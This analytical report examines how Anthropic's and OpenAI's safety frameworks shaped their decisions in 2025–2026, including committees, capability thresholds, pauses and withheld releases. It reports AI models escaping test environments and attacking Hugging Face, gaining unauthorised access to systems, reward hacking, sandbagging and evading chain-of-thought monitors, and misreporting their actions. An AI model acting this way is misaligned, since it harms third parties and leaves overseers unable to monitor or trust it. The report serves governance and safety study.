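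Auditors would probably be most useful for routine checks, such as whether a safeguard is switched on. For eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon filters didn't run on the platforms its contractors used. To find that out, someone had to list all the ways into the model and check each for a filter, but didn't have to estimate the chance of a pandemic. Auditors in other industries do this kind of checking all the time.

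Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it implements the policy, and roughly once a year it commissions an outside firm or organisation to check whether it followed the main procedures. The outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could establish that the officer approved a Risk Report, but it wouldn't assess whether the report was right. Anthropic also doesn't specify that its internal reviewers must be independent of its executives, as internal auditors in Schuett's sense would be.

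### How the frameworks score on governance

In the study by Stelling and colleagues, governance had the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the peer ceiling (75%). The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, scoring 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal audit.

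A score of zero suggests that most developers haven't committed to using auditors on catastrophic risk. Some may still have auditors on staff, since large listed companies commonly employ them to check accounts and other controls.

Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. OpenAI is an exception because it states that the chief executive decides. Even when a company names the decision-maker, that person may face almost no checks from anyone below the board.

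### Reviews before the launch

OpenAI's 2025 framework linked the Safety Advisory Group's work mainly to deployment. It also covered powerful agents that the company used only internally, and it provided for a review during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggested a severe risk at that stage. That earlier review depends on good forecasts, and OpenAI had underestimated the abilities of the models that broke into Hugging Face. Those models were still in a research environment, so a review before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

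OpenAI called its original framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously when it announced its rewrite in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework that would require these documents.

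OpenAI's committees are also involved in the safety reviews it had introduced by November, which take place before internal use and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. OpenAI doesn't promise that the advisory group will look at every model.

OpenAI also enforces some of this through software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room. Researchers must link every job that uses AI agents to an approved safety case, and the job receives an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running that model must check with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail.

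Control Room makes approval much harder to skip. A researcher in a hurry can ignore a policy document, but can't run a job that the computers block. However, Control Room can't ensure that the approval is any good. If the person who signs off on a safety case works for the team that wants to run the experiment, the system will enforce a weak decision.

OpenAI also announced in November that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who complained that this fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised.

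### What committees have done so far

The public record has more about committees that people may have gone around than about committees that stopped something.

Before it had its current committees, OpenAI ran a Deployment Safety Board jointly with Microsoft. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without first getting the board's approval. Microsoft initially disputed this. The tests took place in 2022, before OpenAI had a framework, but the weakness Kokotajlo described is still relevant because a committee can't review a test it isn't told about, and here the people running the test worked for a different company.

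Anthropic has disclosed a smaller case. Its 2023 policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously, and changes to the policy needed the board's approval. Staff later tested models on different tasks without updating the policy. In its review of the first year, Anthropic conceded that the policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update". On that reading, staff changed a test without the required board approval. Anthropic thinks the new tests were better, and they may well have been. It removed the ambiguity from the policy and promised to clarify other ambiguities in advance.

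The most serious accusation comes from the Attorney General of California, whose *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

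These are allegations, and even if they are true, they don't show what the committees did. If staff broke the rules without telling the Safety Advisory Group, better reporting lines would help. If the group objected and was overruled, a real veto would help. If it thought the experiments were fine, OpenAI would need different people on the committee or better evidence for them to look at.

Outsiders would rarely learn which of these had happened. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a model, but it keeps the group's recommendation in internal records. Employees can ask for a summary. Anthropic gives its staff's criticisms of a Risk Report to the board and the Trust, but isn't required to publish them.

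Outsiders cannot see every decision the committees make, so a lack of known blocked launches is weak evidence that the committees do nothing. It would be fairly weak evidence even if outsiders could see them all. If a committee blocks one launch in ten on average, and the cases are independent, the chance that it blocks none of the next ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A strict committee may also have little to block, because teams that expect a refusal will fix the problem first or never submit the model.

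But the same lack of disclosure doesn't support a company's claim that its committee is effective, because a group that approved everything without reading it would leave an identical record. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by stating in each system card what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether leadership followed it, with technical details removed where necessary. The chief executive could still overrule the group, but would have to disclose it publicly.

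## Decisions made after a threshold was declared met

Companies keep most of their committees' records private, but they usually announce when they start treating a model as having reached a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI made five such announcements between May 2025 and November 2026. Outsiders can compare what each framework required with what the company did next, and ask whether the company would have done the same without a framework.

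### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3, its stronger set of defences against misuse and theft. It called this a precaution. Its tests hadn't shown that the model could help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons, but Anthropic could no longer rule that out.

Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 was less voluntary than the word "precaution" suggests. Its policy that spring allowed it to release a model only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the model had crossed one and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that it didn't need stronger ones. A model that might already be at a threshold is not "sufficiently far away" from it, so Anthropic would have needed better evidence or a different policy to release Opus 4 with its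 ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic had been preparing for this for months. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for four layers of defence:

- Access controls would match the safeguards to the customer, so that a vetted safety tester could get a less restricted model than the general public.
- Classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would check prompts and answers in real time. They would update their score as the model wrote, to keep delays short.
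- Slower classifiers would examine conversations afterwards. A small model might scan everything cheaply and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- Staff would look for new jailbreaks, patch them quickly and retrain the classifiers on them.

Anthropic called these plans "non-binding", but they gave its teams about seven months to build what the policy would require.

The main downsides were probably the engineers' time, the computing power used by the classifiers and some wrongly blocked questions. Because the launch went ahead, outsiders can't tell whether it was delayed. The best evidence that the policy mattered is Karnofsky's belief that, without it, Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks.

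The policy seems to have had less influence on security against theft. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before the launch, and outsiders cannot tell whether the original standard would have held the model back.

### OpenAI's two "High" designations

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use software for the user. OpenAI again took a precautionary approach and treated it as having High capability in biology, so the company's framework required strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release.

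OpenAI had announced in June that its models were approaching the High level and that it was strengthening its safeguards, expanding its tests and consulting outside experts. In its framework, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. By July it considered its safeguards adequate, and the designation caused no visible delay.

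In August 2026, OpenAI cited this episode as a case where the framework had guided its actions. That is plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and by July 2025 it had other reasons to act. Anthropic had just added similar safeguards, and a company that released a comparable model without them would have looked reckless. The framework probably had more effect on how early OpenAI prepared than on whether it added safeguards.

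The second designation came in February 2026, when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. At this level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments with this release, which OpenAI denies (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

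The framework's wording leaves some room for argument about which models need misalignment safeguards. OpenAI lists these safeguards as required without any further condition. But in the next column, where it explains why hacking ability is dangerous, it discusses models that also have long-range autonomy, meaning they can carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A company could argue that the requirement covers only models with both abilities. The more natural reading is that it covers every model at the High level, because OpenAI mentions autonomy in its description of the risk and not in the requirement.

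It is also hard to tell how much protection the High standard requires. OpenAI says in the framework that it sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but the framework contains no such figures for cybersecurity. It later became public that GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent model that OpenAI also placed at the High level, refused 59% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests. OpenAI runs classifiers on top of the model's own refusals, so the full system presumably blocks more. But without a published minimum, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 59% met the threshold.

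A precautionary designation below the Critical level does little to restrict a company that has already built the safeguards, because the company can still release the product. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework called for a halt.

### What OpenAI had promised for Critical models

OpenAI's Astra was the first model to test that part of the framework. The table compares what OpenAI wrote in April 2025 with what it did in August and September 2026.

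| Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's conduct, 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any of its models reaches Critical | It announced a rewrite on 18 August, then judged Astra under the old text on 1 September |
| It will halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard for safeguards and security | It paused Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules and continued work that did |
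| It will require additional safeguards during development for models that reach Critical or that it forecasts will do so | It isolated Astra's test environments, tightened protection of its weights and monitored all its use of tools |
| It will release a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | It judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions |

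OpenAI missed the first of these. This was not a breach, because the framework describes the update as an expectation, not a promise.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI complied with the halt. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. It paused some Astra work but continued other training and evaluation runs that met the new security rules. On 28 August it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. Four days later, in "Path to Astra", OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

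This sequence meant the requirement to halt never clearly applied. Before 1 September, OpenAI could say that Astra hadn't yet reached Critical, and from that day it could say that it had specified and built the necessary safeguards. On a strict reading of the requirement, OpenAI should have stopped all further work on Astra until it had a written standard. But OpenAI acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof, and that probably reduced the risk more than a full halt that began only on 1 September would have.

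### How OpenAI judged Astra and its safeguards

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

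Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped from the browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It also combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra met the threshold. The conclusion is hard to dismiss as merely convenient, although OpenAI also advertises Astra by calling it the best hacker the company has ever built.

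The framework lacked a Critical standard, and "Path to Astra" comes closest to providing one. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to prevent malicious users from developing new exploits or attacking hardened targets, and had to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own. It gave no figures for how reliable the safeguards had to be.

The evidence OpenAI published was mostly encouraging. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the cyber jailbreak requests, compared with 41% for Sol. OpenAI also built traps from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents were running when they broke into Hugging Face. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

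However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI points out that these findings mostly come from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra generally respects restrictions better than Sol does. That may be a good reason to release Astra, but monitoring was the second of OpenAI's defences against a misaligned model, and the decline had no fixed consequence because the framework set no minimum for how well monitors must be able to read a model's reasoning.

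### What Astra's threshold cost OpenAI, and what caused it

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI hasn't published the original release date, so it's unclear how much of this time, if any, was a delay caused by the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that even on 1 September OpenAI declined to give a specific release date.

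OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards. A significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) might have to approve a flagged action before continuing, while a flagged task submitted through the programming interface would stop.

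OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But OpenAI had just discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it would have tightened security after that with or without a framework. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI maintained that the new measures were not solely a response to the break-in. Altman gave the broader reason that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

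OpenAI's different treatment of Sol and Astra helps separate the two causes. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Once it decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Since the company, month and incident were the same for both models, the threshold is a reasonable explanation for the extra monitoring. The comparison is imperfect because Astra was also better at hacking, and OpenAI's staff might have monitored it more closely regardless of its classification.

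The restrictions on Astra's release are probably also due in part to the threshold. The two-week pause in training is not good evidence that the threshold had an effect, since OpenAI linked that pause to the break-in. The framework's main effect may have been to make OpenAI announce a problem with an unreleased model within a day of finding it, so customers and journalists could ask what the company would do.

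### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic made its determination about AI research in a less prominent place. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to file a prospectus that described the risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the text:

- On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. It also stated that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
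- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened: it had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration until later. The amended prospectus also warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are compatible because the threshold can be met in two ways. One is for AI to replace Anthropic's research staff, which the company didn't think Mythos 5.2 was close to doing. The other, which Anthropic relied on in declaring the threshold met, is a doubled rate of progress. An expected doubling also counts, provided that AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial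 part of it.

One good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores show how fast a company was working when it built its existing models. By the time the scores reveal an acceleration, much of the work that needed supervision is over. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic didn't identify the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them, and it withheld forecasts, among other material, from METR's public report.

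The evidence had been close to the threshold for some time. In August, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't met the threshold by mid-July. With a margin that small, the company's obligations after it declares the threshold met matter a great deal.

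### What the policy required in November

Under the policy in force since July, Anthropic planned to respond in five ways:

1. It would record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.
2. It would carry out ambitious security research.
3. It would assess its models' alignment systematically, by examining their internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour.
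4. It would outdo its bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks in its own safeguards.
5. It would describe its progress and findings in Risk Reports, subject to outside review.

The list did not include a halt. Anthropic separately promises in the policy to delay if it has a significant lead over its competitors, but reaching the threshold doesn't trigger that promise by itself.

Anthropic had also started some of this work long before November. It launched its ambitious research projects by April 2026 and reached its target for finding jailbreaks in October, so for these two items the determination required it to continue or maintain that work. The first item, recording and searching all critical development work, was the most likely to cause inconvenience because it affects nearly everyone who does that work.

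Under the May 2025 policy, the same determination would probably have required Anthropic to pause training unless it could provide at least ASL-4 security. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic has since changed the definition of the threshold, but it suggests that the February rewrite did more than the November finding to determine what happened next.

### The delayed training run

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, having already moved dozens, and had built restricted computing clusters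 for its most sensitive models.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Of all these measures, the wait addresses the AI research threshold most directly, because it slows the process in which each model helps to build the next. It was not one of the policy's planned responses.

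Anthropic doesn't appear to attribute the delay to the policy. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said no incident or specific concern had prompted it and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Neither that story nor Mathur's mentions the policy or its threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's actions as first steps towards following a framework, but that framework is Amodei's own proposal for legislation. Since April, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to, and the delay fits that description.

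The dates also suggest that the threshold did not cause the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus of 26 October. If this was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it at least 15 days before it declared the threshold met. It may have acted because it expected to reach the threshold soon, but it could easily have said so.

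In substance, though, the delay resembles the pause that Anthropic gave up in February. The company held back training until it had better security, as the old policy would have required. This time Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself and promised to extend it if the company isn't satisfied by January.

A six-week delay is a real concession when, as Amodei argued, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays" in launching models. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but this is little evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

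### The critics and Anthropic's answer

More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September, called for a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. "At this point, the companies are the problem," he said, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, compared autonomous AI development to something a comic-book villain would try. Habryka worried that a listed company would be under more pressure to keep its competitive advantage, and so might develop AI more aggressively.

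These critics object to what Anthropic is trying to do, so better compliance with its policy wouldn't satisfy them. Mowshowitz had made a related point in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, written after he read the first version of the prospectus, where he described recursive self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan. If he is right, the threshold marks the point at which that plan begins to work, and a rule that stopped Anthropic there would be extremely expensive to keep.

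Tech Trenches complains more narrowly that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The author accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The same objection applies to the 14-day wait, since Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

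Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits and that it is possible to build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he writes. He does want to slow down and proposes a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. He concedes that voluntary commitments aren't enough, because one careless company could put everyone at risk.

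Amodei's argument about competitors is a better reply to Coxon than to Tech Trenches. If he is right, a ban that applied only to Anthropic would achieve little. But competition doesn't explain why outsiders can't check a delay that Anthropic has already chosen. The company could have given its embedded evaluators the original schedule and let them confirm the change.

### How strongly each case shows influence

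The grades below reflect how differently the company would probably have acted without its framework. A case gets a high grade only if the company did something burdensome that the framework required and that other pressures don't easily explain. Claude Opus 4 gets the highest grade based on Karnofsky's account, so its grade is only as reliable as that account.

| Case | What the company did | Why it might have done so anyway | Evidence of influence |
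|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Built strong defences against jailbreaks, but narrowed its security standard before the launch | Fear of liability and of helping someone make a weapon | Fairly strong for misuse, weak for security |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Prepared biological safeguards before release | The same fears, and Anthropic's example | Moderate, mainly on timing |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated the model as High in cybersecurity, with a dispute over whether it kept its commitments | Customers' and governments' concern about hacking | Weak |
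| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Paused some work, extended monitoring and restricted cyber functions | The Hugging Face break-in | Moderate |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold, November 2026 | Declared the threshold met, and separately delayed a training run | Disclosure to investors, and Amodei's wider campaign to slow the industry | Weak |

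## Pauses and withheld releases that no threshold triggered

Anthropic's delay of a training run was one of several costly decisions to hold back in 2026 that no capability threshold required. Anthropic and OpenAI also suspended training, stopped some tests and withheld finished models from the public, usually because something had gone wrong or because staff disliked what they saw in testing. These decisions may mean that frameworks matter little, since the companies held back without being told to, or that frameworks had prepared them to stop even where no threshold applied.

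### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic worried that attackers would use this ability if it released the model publicly.

Anthropic's policy didn't require the restriction. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic writes that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had stopped naming cyber risk two months earlier. On the threats it still covered, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk remained low, and it thought the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would stay low even after a general release. The policy would apparently have allowed that release.

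Anthropic also delayed widespread internal use of the model for a 24-hour alignment review, the first it had carried out at that stage, because it was concerned that the model might damage internal infrastructure. Widespread internal use began on 24 February.

Better filters seem to have ended the restriction, at least for later models. By the end of August, Anthropic was offering ordinary customers Claude Fable 5, with filters that block prohibited hacking in real time. It was providing partners with Claude Mythos 5, which runs without those filters.

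### OpenAI's two-week pause

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which jobs could restart.

OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During that time, staff ran test attacks on the company's research environments, strengthened them and extended its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune (2026). The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI published its report on the attack.

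OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The threshold may therefore have contributed to the pause without requiring it. OpenAI's announcement lists the work done during the two weeks but gives no standard the company had to meet before restarting.

### Anthropic's halts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, for several weeks.

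Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI about what had to change before work resumed. It restarted its own evaluations with a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to agree to cut off internet access by default, check the test environment before every evaluation and tell the model exactly what it may access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

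Anthropic had also interrupted its work earlier in the year, before it knew of these incidents. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model showed signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task). In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It had been adding environments faster than it could vet them, and it had found that some runs were accidentally training models on their own written reasoning, which could teach them to hide that reasoning. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after staff fixed them.

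The same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot during a training task that was supposed to run offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

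The training suspension lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised to resume only once it was confident it had fixed the problem, a condition that only OpenAI could judge. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

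In the same month, OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint also reported that the model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

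OpenAI gave up a product launch but expects to use the base of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for further training and for later models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

Read strictly, OpenAI's framework could justify this decision. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as its predecessor, it needed safeguards against misalignment, and one claim OpenAI suggests for such a case is that the model "consistently understands and follows user or system instructions". But neither Mint nor The Korea Times reports that Jain cited the framework, and in November OpenAI said only that it had needed more time to meet its "safety standards". Without a published figure for the standard, outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether earlier models would have passed.

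Meta also delayed a Muse model in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Meta had seen its models escape from test environments, but that doesn't establish why Meta delayed this one, so the case is little help in judging what frameworks do.

### What the frameworks had said about testing

In April 2025, fifteen months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI warned in its framework's entry for High cyber capability that a model able to bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critical reading from 2025, praised the framework for giving prominence to misalignment during internal use but called the proposed safeguards inadequate.

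The required safeguards did not clearly apply where the harm occurred. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and a capability test is not obviously a deployment. Models rated High needed security controls during development, but only models that had reached Critical, or were forecast to, needed the full set of safeguards at that stage. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* added little, because it covers internal use only "in some cases" and most of its risk levels for loss of control are "exploratory".

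The framework's own tests also created danger. To learn what a determined attacker could get a model to do, OpenAI promised to test a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds. A serious cyber test therefore means giving hacking tasks to a model with some of its restraints removed. The framework's chapter on testing covers how hard testers should try to draw out the model's abilities, but it sets no standard for containing the model during tests.

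OpenAI could have made these tests much safer with tools it already had. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. Those protections might interfere with a test of a model's full ability, but monitoring need not, and OpenAI had not switched its monitors on for these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

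Anthropic's policy had a similar gap. It defined sabotage as a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampering with that organisation's systems or decisions, and so making later harm more likely. This definition poorly fits a model that leaves an outside tester's environment and enters a stranger's computer. Anthropic's security drive in the spring also largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

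The table compares what each company had before July with what it added afterwards. Several of the later entries are operating rules that the companies announced in blog posts, so they may not appear in a framework.

| Matter | Before July 2026 | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: isolation | Sandbox escape named as a risk | No live internet access during frontier training, and stronger isolation |
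| OpenAI: monitoring | Many frontier training runs and most internal coding agents | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at Sol's level or above |
| OpenAI: review before internal use | Only for significant new agents | A safety review before any model moves from research to internal use |
| OpenAI: stopping a run | An incident response plan | Clearer rules on when to escalate, and on who can stop or restart a run |
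| Anthropic: outside testers | Reliance mainly on how the tester had configured the environment | Required practices for isolation, scope and live monitoring |
| Anthropic: alignment tests | Audits that missed the problem | Tests aimed at it, such as a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution |

Both companies had recognised in their written rules that a model could do harm before release, but most of their specific rules for preventing such harm during tests came after it had happened.

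### Did events or frameworks produce the restraint?

The timing at OpenAI suggests that events mattered more than its framework. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent communicating and accessing the internet without authorisation, but the company didn't begin stopping the evaluations until 19 July. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. Throughout those seven weeks it had a framework, a Safety Advisory Group and working monitors, and none of them led it to stop the evaluations. The difference by late July was that its models had attacked another company.

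A source told Axios that the attack began a broader shift in how AI developers thought about scaling safely. Outside pressure on developers also grew, and OpenAI made its September decisions under far more scrutiny than it had faced in May. By late September, Florida was asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without additional safeguards, and OpenAI had apologised to Australia because its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. The Office of Rep. Casar sent Anthropic a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered.

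But pressure can't explain everything, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and froze its training environments months before the summer's disclosures. Those decisions show that managers will sometimes make sacrifices without a scandal, but not that the framework was the reason. Anthropic traces its monitoring of training to Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it didn't detect until late in training, and doesn't attribute the monitoring to its policy.

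The case for frameworks is that a company can stop quickly only if it already has staff monitoring for problems, tests that reveal them and someone with the authority to act. Anthropic had been running cyber evaluations since February 2025, which helped it recognise how large a jump Mythos Preview was. When it needed to look for incidents, it had records of 141,006 evaluation runs to search. A company without such tests might have released the model and learned about its abilities only after people had been harmed.

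It is less clear how much of this preparation came from frameworks. OpenAI's framework tracked cyber risk and required tests for it. Anthropic ran cyber tests even though its policy never made cyber risk a formal category, so at least some developers would probably have built such tests without a rule.

OpenAI stopped within hours of the warning in September, whereas in the spring it had taken weeks. The July attack was probably the main reason, because that was when OpenAI extended its monitoring to all such runs. The framework may also have contributed, since the monitors predated the attack and the framework had listed this kind of oversight among its safeguards.

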